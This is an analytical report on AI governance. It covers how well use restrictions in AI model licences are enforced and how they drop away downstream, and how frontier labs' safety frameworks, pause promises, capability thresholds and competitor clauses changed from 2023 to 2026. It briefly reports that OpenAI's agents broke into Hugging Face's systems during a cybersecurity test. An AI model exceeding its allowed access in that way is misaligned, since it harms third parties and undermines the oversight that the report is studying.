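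About half the users customised the list. The rest apparently accepted it unchanged, as research on sticky defaults would predict. The ten mandatory clauses appeared in all 308 licences because the tool required them, so their presence isn't evidence that users wanted them. The tool could keep early clauses in use for years even if nobody likes them much.

The study also found that tools for tracking whether people obey the restrictions are "severely lacking". A scanner may identify a model in a program, but it can't easily detect whether someone is using the program to harass a neighbour. Universities and small organisations, which often publish models, have little capacity to investigate.

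### Whether anyone could enforce the restrictions

Even a developer who discovered a violation might lose in court. A licence can normally restrict a use because the licensor has the right to forbid it. For example, a photographer who owns the copyright in a picture can let newspapers but not advertisers print it, and can sue an advertiser who prints it anyway. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that AI developers probably have no such right in their models' weights or outputs. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated process produces the weights. Weights may also be purely functional, and copyright doesn't protect functional things.

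The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids people to copy material that copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. The duty to pass on the restrictions is meant to create a new agreement each time the model is passed on, but this fails as soon as one person leaves the restrictions out. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post about the BigScience licence, describes a case in which another company improves a BigScience model and someone uses the new version to harass a stranger. The victim, BigScience and the other company might all be able to sue, or none of them might.

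As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce the use restrictions in its licence, despite obvious opportunities. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassment, yet people used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued websites that had misused open models in this way, but the developers did not. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, though they regret that developers may lack a way to stop harmful ones.

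The best defence of use restrictions is that a licence can change behaviour without a lawsuit. Companies with lawyers tend to avoid terms that might be enforceable, and many developers will correct a mistake when someone points it out. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, reported 60 licence conflicts to software projects. Developers confirmed eleven and had already fixed eight. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licences, such as Llama 2's. But developers had not confirmed most of the reports, and correcting a licence doesn't show that anyone stopped a harmful use. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) makes a more modest case for the licences, as a way to express expectations alongside other forms of oversight.

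Legislation could also make use restrictions enforceable where copyright doesn't. California's AI Transparency Act, which Henderson and Lemley discuss, requires certain developers to make licensees preserve a system's ability to mark content as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. These duties come from the statute, so they don't depend on who owns the weights. The statute also requires the developer to act, which an ordinary responsible AI licence doesn't.

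### Restrictions that disappear downstream

People who modify a model and upload the result sometimes change its licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of modified models with those of the models they came from. The licences differed in about 15% of pairs. The changes tended to be from restrictive terms, such as those of Llama, Google's Gemma models and the RAIL family, to permissive licences such as Apache and MIT. The other 85% kept the same licence, but many of those licences had no use restrictions.

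*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found incompatible terms in more than a third of the licence histories it could trace among language models. Switches from an AI-specific licence with restrictions to an ordinary licence accounted for 19.3% of these incompatibilities.

The losses are much greater when developers build models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) matched models with software on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that only 0.4% of AI-specific licences carried over to the application. Their *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found 4.2% in a different sample. Of the 321 applications in that sample that used BigCode's StarCoder model and stated a licence, 314 had dropped the model's licence category.

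These figures probably overstate the number of violations. The later study is based on licence labels rather than the full terms, so it could miss restrictions a developer included elsewhere. Some applications also contain no copy of the model and download it from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still available. But BLOOM's licence, for example, requires developers to make their own users comply, and someone who sees only an application's permissive label has no reason to look for further restrictions.

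### Developers who left the form

The original developers have been changing their licences too. In the 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, RAILs covered 12.1% of models with a stated licence, about half their share in January 2024. The number of models under RAILs still grew to nearly 80,000 because Hugging Face grew so quickly. Jewitt and colleagues counted AI-specific licences more broadly and put their share at 19% in April 2025, so some of the apparent decline may reflect differences in classification.

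Several developers changed their licence terms between releases. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's developers moved to an open-source licence and later returned to a RAIL. Google's earlier Gemma models came with a separate list of forbidden uses, and in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google reserved the right to update that list. In April 2026 Google dropped this arrangement for new models and released Gemma 4 under the Apache licence.

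In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google said that Apache offered "well-understood terms" and saved developers from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". This is the learning benefit that Kahan and Klausner described, but here it favoured a much older standard over the newer one. Google may also have wanted to match competitors such as Alibaba and Mistral, which already offered prominent models without use restrictions. Its existing licence did little to stop it from changing terms for the next model, even though users had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants.

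Early wording therefore persisted mainly where people copied a licence or had to pass on its restrictions. The duty to pass them on is deliberate lock-in, since someone who modifies Stable Diffusion can't properly release the result under the Apache licence, even if they would prefer to. Many people appear to ignore such duties. The original developers are free to change licences and have often done so.

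Where the wording survived, it probably constrained people only a little. The restrictions can be quite specific about what users must not do, but they commit the developer to almost nothing. BigScience didn't promise to look for violations or sue over them, and it usually wouldn't know who its users were, whereas a company that sells AI to a government at least knows its customer. Some people may have read the restrictions and abandoned a harmful project. Counts of licences don't capture such cases, so the effect may be larger than the available evidence suggests.

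## How company safety frameworks have changed since 2023

When a company changes its safety framework, the new version replaces the old one, whereas a developer that changes a model's licence normally has to leave the old terms in force for copies that people have already downloaded. If the early wording of safety frameworks has lasted, either the companies wanted to keep it or something other than the law kept them from changing it.

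### What the later frameworks copied

METR's first comparison, from August 2024, covered three frameworks. All three set capability thresholds, promised to protect model weights from theft, and named conditions for halting development or release. By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks to compare. The table shows how many contained each of the nine common elements METR identified.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
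|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board | 12 |
| Provisions for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The outline spread widely, but a third of the companies left out any condition for halting development, which may be the most expensive promise to keep. Companies also mostly used their own wording. For example, several set a threshold for models that help unskilled people make biological weapons, but they described those people differently. Anthropic wrote of people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI of "novice" actors, and Magic, which builds coding models, of a "non-expert malicious actor".

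Companies have adopted the common outline more widely than the strong clauses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

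The gap was widest in governance, where a framework combining the best practices would have scored 75% and the median score was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks are public, so a company could quickly copy a competitor's clause on either subject. Few have done so, presumably because they don't want the obligation.

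That explanation works less well for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined would have scored only 39%. No company has written good clauses for others to copy, and the methods may not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and their scoring involves judgement. But the field's youth doesn't excuse the gap between companies, because every practice behind the 54% already appears in some competitor's framework.

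Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They could have copied this wording from one another, but any company that wants to keep its options open would write this way on its own.

### Twelve revisions, line by line

Scores and counts like these describe the frameworks at one date, while *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks them over time. Zhu collected 43 files containing the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their changes. Seven companies had issued more than one version. For twelve of their revisions, Zhu matched each commitment in the old text with its counterpart in the new one.

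In this study, a commitment is any statement of what a company does, will do or may do. Material changes are those that alter what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firmly it binds them, what they disclose or what consequence follows. In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Commitments in the old version | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
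|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first to second (2026) | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, first to 2.0 (2026) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
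| xAI, four revisions (2025–26) | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

By these figures, a single revision materially changed about 57% of the 536 existing commitments. The software sellers that Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor studied changed about 5% of their terms in seven years. The two measures differ, because the licence study recorded only 32 standard terms, while Zhu looked for any shift in what a promise requires. Even so, the safety frameworks clearly do not stay fixed the way software licences do.

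The rate varied a lot between revisions. xAI altered 1 of 42 commitments when it edited a ten-day-old draft, while Anthropic altered 60 of 69 in version 3.0. The 57% figure overstates the average because Zhu left out several smaller revisions. Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit in five of them, so those five had little to add to a study of what companies fail to disclose.

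As a check, Zhu traced one of the five excluded revisions, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic weakened four commitments, added one and left the other 56 unchanged. If the other four revisions were similar, including all five would lower the overall rate to about 39%.

Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them. Some of this imbalance comes from the method. When a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu recorded it as weaker. Leaving out these mixed cases reduces the share to 70%. Zhu also treated a plain statement such as "we test every model" as the firmest kind of promise, so it could only become less firm. But most of the changes concerned scope, actors or consequences, where a commitment can be either strengthened or weakened.

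The frameworks have become longer, as privacy policies did. Companies added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, there would be about 250 strengthenings and 230 weakenings. But this method counts a promise to withhold a dangerous model the same as a promise to discuss the policy once a year, so it can't show whether the frameworks became stronger overall.

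Zhu doesn't report how often firm promises survived compared with vague ones, which would be the most useful figure for studying entrenchment. Other researchers could calculate it, because the published data include the old and new text of every commitment.

The examples that Zhu quotes suggest that specific wording is vulnerable to being loosened or removed. Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. Naver, a South Korean internet company, dropped its goal of testing models every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. xAI replaced a maximum rate of dishonest answers on a particular test with unspecified "risk acceptance criteria". In another example, a commitment that the company "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe, became a statement that it "may" do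 so "if deemed necessary". Zhu chose many of these examples to illustrate weakening, so they don't show how common it is. But Zhu also reports that companies across the sample repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds.

### What the companies told their readers

A company may keep a safety commitment it regrets because people would notice if it changed the text. This deterrent works only if outsiders can find out what changed, and often they have to compare the two versions themselves.

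Zhu checked whether a reader could learn about each material change from the company's own explanation. xAI had published no explanation. The other companies' eight revisions contained 392 changes, including additions. For 64% of these, the explanation did not show both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not mention even the kind of commitment involved.

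Under the strict test, 70% of weakenings failed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient test, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to say that they had weakened it. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" without saying that the discussions would be half as frequent.

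Longer explanations were not much better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but omitted 27 of 86 changes. Listing changes as separate items seemed to help, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The clearest record is a marked-up copy, which Anthropic provides for most of its recent versions but not for 3.0, its largest revision.

Companies have also replaced framework files without changing the version number. Meta did this with its first framework in 2025, deleting words so that the framework covered only models that exceed the most advanced ones, and no longer those that match them.

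Zhu makes no claim about motive, and the people who write these explanations may be proudest of what they have added. The coding also needs an outside check, because Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the first round and Claude models ran all the reliability tests. Zhu reviewed hundreds of the entries, but no other person coded the texts.

In a sample of fifty entries, the share of weakenings was 77% and 78% when coded by two other Claude models, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. Most of the differences in coding were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the finding that most changes were weakenings.

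### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training larger models or delay releasing new ones whenever its safety measures fell behind. It abandoned this promise in two steps.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, covered cases where a model needs stronger safeguards that aren't ready. The company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's explanation.

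*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats the original pause commitment as continuing through version 2.2. Both readings have some support. The general promise was gone, but version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training if a new model was as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place. The company had also promised to delete model weights as a further step.

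Anthropic dropped both promises in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and keeps them separate from the company's own commitments. The policy still requires Anthropic to delay, but only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

The company openly said it made this change because it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could still achieve. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who didn't want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

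The second comparison arguably supports the old policy. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he knows that he will later want to steer towards the rocks. A promise to pause is likewise most useful when the company would rather continue. The counterargument is that one company's pause achieves little if the others continue, and may even put the least careful company in the lead.

In July 2024, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", according to the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not fund a company whose safety promises reduced its returns. Their prediction fits what happened to Anthropic's pause promise, although the company kept some version of it for almost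 two and a half years.

People outside the company may also have relied on the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to commitments it later dropped. Contract law sometimes protects people who rely on a promise, but readers of a safety framework have no contract. They depend mostly on the company's concern for its reputation, which didn't stop Anthropic from removing this clause.

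Version 3.0 relies partly on a public list of goals instead. One of them, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 1, 2027, was to build an internal method for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October 2026.

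A goal like this is more specific than many commitments, and anyone can check the date. But Anthropic wrote the goal and judged its own success, and it had said at the start that it was only moderately confident of succeeding. It can also change a goal before the deadline, though it publishes a record of the change. By the definition of a strong commitment, the goal is weaker than the old promise to pause, which named a consequence the company would dislike.

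Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the companies cited what competitors might do. Members of the review's seven-expert panel called this a "moving goalpost". The review also credited these companies with publishing fuller frameworks.

In a single revision, Meta added 57 commitments and changed its response to a "high" risk model from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The new text calls for strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack, so Zhu recorded the change in response as mixed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. That objection applies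 to the panel's grades, but anyone can confirm the changes in wording from the documents.

### A missing number at Google DeepMind

A threshold can also become looser without disappearing. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reached it if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Seven months later, the company released version 3.0 and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under this version, a model reached the threshold only if it "has been used" in this way, and the acceleration was from "historical rates".

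In a hypothetical example, AI progress runs at 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024, then at 15 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The 2026 rate is double the old baseline of 10 units, so the model responsible for the increase has reached the threshold. But that rate is only a third higher than the rate in 2025. The new wording lets the company choose which years count as historical and decide whether an increase of one third is substantial.

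The other edits may matter more than the loss of "2x", which Zhu emphasises but which was only an example even in the old text. Without the fixed years, the baseline can rise along with the technology. Removing the word "can" means that a model able to accelerate research doesn't count until somebody has used it to do so, which makes the threshold less useful as a warning.

After loosening the wording of its framework in 2025, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six in its next revision, in April 2026. Neither the early wording nor the 2025 wording was hard to change.

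### Revision as learning

Companies may have loosened their frameworks because the first versions were badly designed. Nobody had operated under one in 2023. According to the critical essay on version 3.0, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He wasn't at the company when it made those commitments.

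Some of the edits fit this explanation well. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a new model used four times the "effective compute" of an earlier one, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 dropped this rule and relied on risk reports every three to six months. Zhu recorded this as a weakening, but outsiders can check a date more easily than an estimate of effective compute, and little is lost by dropping the compute threshold if it measured the wrong thing.

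Learning could also explain why most of the edits weakened commitments. If companies deliberately began with cautious promises, they would mostly learn from experience which ones they could relax. But self-interest would lead to many of the same edits, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The same difficulty arose with software sellers, who tended to withdraw generous terms after trying them.

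A company that changes its safety framework because it has learned something should be able to say which test failed or which safeguard proved unnecessary. The main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its commitment to pause was what its competitors were doing. It also wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels" of capability, so it had not yet operated under the strictest rules.

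Karnofsky says from experience that the old policy put real pressure on Anthropic, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. A rule that stops all work once a model crosses a line gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. This is a good argument for having someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the line, but a less convincing one for removing the requirement to stop.

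Both explanations probably apply. Under either, research on why contract terms are sticky explains little about these texts. Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised central provisions within a year or two of writing them, without waiting for a court ruling or a coordinated move by the industry. Only the general structure of thresholds and safeguards has persisted the way boilerplate does.

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

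A threshold has little effect until a model reaches it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached an important one.

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be at this level.

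OpenAI then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

The threshold was only partly responsible for the two-week pause, which came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in the break-in. Such an accident might have led to much the same pause even without a framework.

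On September 1, four days after OpenAI restarted the large training run, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and announced that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which allowed the company to release the model. In tests with requests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of those that sought forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI also added other layers of protection and at first limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. Its *Safety overview* later called Astra the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed".

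Because of the clause, OpenAI tested for the threshold, admitted that Astra had reached it, and spent money and time on safeguards. But the decision to release depended on the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI decided what that meant. An outsider who thought 91.5% was too low could not have shown that the company had broken its promise. OpenAI has also said it will revise and extend the framework, so the wording may not apply to the next such model.

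Anthropic's threshold concerned AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Unlike Google DeepMind's threshold, it included a figure when the question became urgent, but the wording was recent. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in June and July 2026, according to the changelog of a companion document it wrote for regulatory compliance. The second revision brought the threshold into line with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy's section headings had barely changed since version 3.0, so here too the structure lasted longer than the content.

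METR questioned Anthropic's judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, agreed that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for its newest model that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns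 the direction of the company's research. Anthropic could have postponed the announcement by applying the threshold only to the single model, but it chose not to.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has a section on the company's "voluntary actions".

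Anthropic paused the release of its next model nine months after it had dropped its remaining promise to pause training until its security was strong enough. It acted cautiously despite having weakened its written commitments, though stronger ones might not have guaranteed caution either. The company was facing growing criticism from people concerned about AI safety, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that investors will always punish a delay. Because the old promise is gone, Anthropic can largely decide for itself how long this delay lasts.

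## Provisions that let a company relax safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones

Several companies that loosened their safety frameworks pointed to what competitors might do. Some of their frameworks already included a competitor provision, which lets a company lower its safeguards, or discount a risk, because another developer's model has weaker safeguards. The company can then follow a careless competitor without breaking or rewriting its policy.

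These provisions depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. For example, a terrorist group might have a 2% chance of making a biological weapon with existing tools and a 3% chance with a company's new AI model. The absolute risk is 3%, and the model's marginal risk is one percentage point. If a competitor then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the group's chance is 3% whatever the company does, so the company's model appears to add no risk. A company that used the tools of 2023 as its baseline would still count the extra percentage point.

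In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 measured risk against competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

### From an emergency exception to an ordinary one

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". If a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

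The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the company's promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a capability threshold without equivalent ones and this posed a serious risk to the world. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first, although it promised to press the US government for regulation.

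Four more companies published related wording in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The table compares the clauses.

| Text | Trigger | What the company may lower | Duty to disclose or consult | Floor on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Reckless bad actor, imminent catastrophe | Its restrictions | Consult governments | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and seek US regulation | Sources differ |
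| Meta, February 2025 | The harm could happen without Meta's model | Its rating of the risk | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others in the field don't adopt similar protocols | Its use of the framework's protocols | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open models, already give similar help | Its rating of the model's capability | None in the clause | None in the clause |
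| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Its finding that a threshold is met | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards for that type of risk | Acknowledge the change publicly | Above the other developer's |

Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI referred to other developers' safety measures. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared what a model can do with what people could already do without it. Amazon is the most doubtful example because its wording mentions internet search but no competing models. Williams and colleagues include it because "existing tools" might cover competing models.

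OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the 2025 texts. The company must "rigorously confirm" that the situation has occurred, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and share information to show that its safeguards are still better than the other developer's. OpenAI described these conditions when it announced the new framework, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day or so. Most of the conditions depend on OpenAI's own judgment, so the clause still leaves the company a lot of discretion.

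Sources differ on whether Anthropic's 2024 clause set a similar minimum for safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic had promised to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer", but the passage that Williams and colleagues quote contains no such promise.

Within months, in September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted the sentence that made its use of the protocols depend on others. It also changed the grounds for lowering security. The old text allowed this if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", while the new text required only that similar public models had weaker security. The old condition provided some evidence that the model was safe, which the new one does not. Zhu dates Google's competitor provision to this revision because the revision extended the comparison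 to deployment decisions, while Williams and colleagues date the provision to February.

### Anthropic reverses the default

Until 2026, Anthropic's framework required safeguards unless the exception applied. Version 3.0, from February 2026, reversed this default for the company's most advanced models. Anthropic now states what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and promises to delay a model for safety only in certain competitive situations.

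Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, covers two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match those competitors' safety, and delay if necessary.

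Uncertainty about competitors can now release Anthropic from its promise to delay. Suppose Anthropic and four competitors all have highly capable models. Three competitors publish convincing evidence of safety, and the fourth publishes nothing. Anthropic has no obligation to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and doesn't have strong evidence about all four competitors. Under the 2024 wording, the fourth company's silence would not have been enough to justify lowering safeguards, because Anthropic would first have had to conclude that the company lacked equivalent ones.

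The new policy is stricter about procedure. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. If this reasoning is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay a model in the meantime.

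The six-of-thirteen count is as of October 2025. Microsoft issued a new framework in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta did so in April. The latest Amazon and OpenAI versions in Zhu's September 2026 collection still dated from 2025. OpenAI (2026) stated in May that its framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

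### Copying or a common response

The texts share few phrases, whereas the Stable Diffusion licence repeated most of BLOOM's restrictions word for word. The dates are also evidence against simple copying. In Zhu's records, the frameworks from Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon are dated between February 3 and 9, 2025, which left these companies little time to draft from one another's published texts.

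All four could have read Anthropic's 2024 policy, but their wording has other likely sources. Researchers were already discussing marginal risk, including in a 2024 paper on open models led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani. Asking whether a model adds anything to an internet search is also an obvious way to assess its danger, even for a company that has never thought about competitors' safeguards.

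OpenAI is the company most likely to have borrowed the structure of its clause from Anthropic, though the terms differ. Its clause appeared six months after Anthropic's and makes the same argument in the same order. Both say that if another developer crosses a threshold without matching safeguards, the company's own safeguards achieve less, so the company may lower them if it says so publicly. OpenAI added a duty to confirm the facts and left out the promise to seek regulation. It also limited how far the safeguards could be lowered, which Anthropic's clause may or may not have done.

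The six companies were also the only members that the Frontier Model Forum listed in its 2025 report. The other seven companies and institutes with frameworks were not on that list. The members may have discussed such provisions with one another, but the report described their different approaches after they had published them and didn't offer a model clause.

Most plausibly, competition led several companies to the general idea, and OpenAI then borrowed some of Anthropic's structure. The published texts can't prove this, because they don't show who read whose drafts, what members said in meetings, or whether a company would have written the clause without an example to follow. That evidence would have to come from drafts or interviews.

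### The case for lowering safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI justify their provisions by arguing that safeguards achieve less when a similar model is available without them. In its 2024 clause, Anthropic called the extra risk from lowering its safeguards in that situation "small". Since 2026 it has also argued that a careful company that pauses alone may lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, while the least careful companies set the pace.

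Companies also have commercial reasons for including these provisions, though they don't state them openly in their frameworks. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum warned that a fixed standard could "handicap development" if others proceeded with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues reply that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff.

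Other industries compare risks, but rarely to justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the comparison there keeps safety from declining. Biology offers a closer parallel, since one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight.

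### Three things a company would have to know

Williams and colleagues divide the argument into three steps. The company must first establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough to have crossed a threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before determining whether the model required them. Even METR, which had access to internal data, could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. A company judging a competitor's model would usually know much less, and might have to rely on announcements that exaggerate what the model can do. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic did some in 2025.

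To use such a provision, a company must show that its competitor's safeguards are weaker. This is difficult because developers keep some safeguards secret, and others leave no obvious trace in a model's answers. Two companies can also get the same protection from different methods. A company that overlooks a competitor's safeguards may wrongly conclude that it can remove its own. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which competitive situation it is in.

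Finally, lowering the safeguards must leave the total risk roughly unchanged. For deliberate misuse, this holds only if criminals know about the competitor's unguarded model and can easily switch to it. Some may know only the more famous model, or lack the skill and computing power to run an open one. Criminals may also find two models with different strengths more useful together than either alone.

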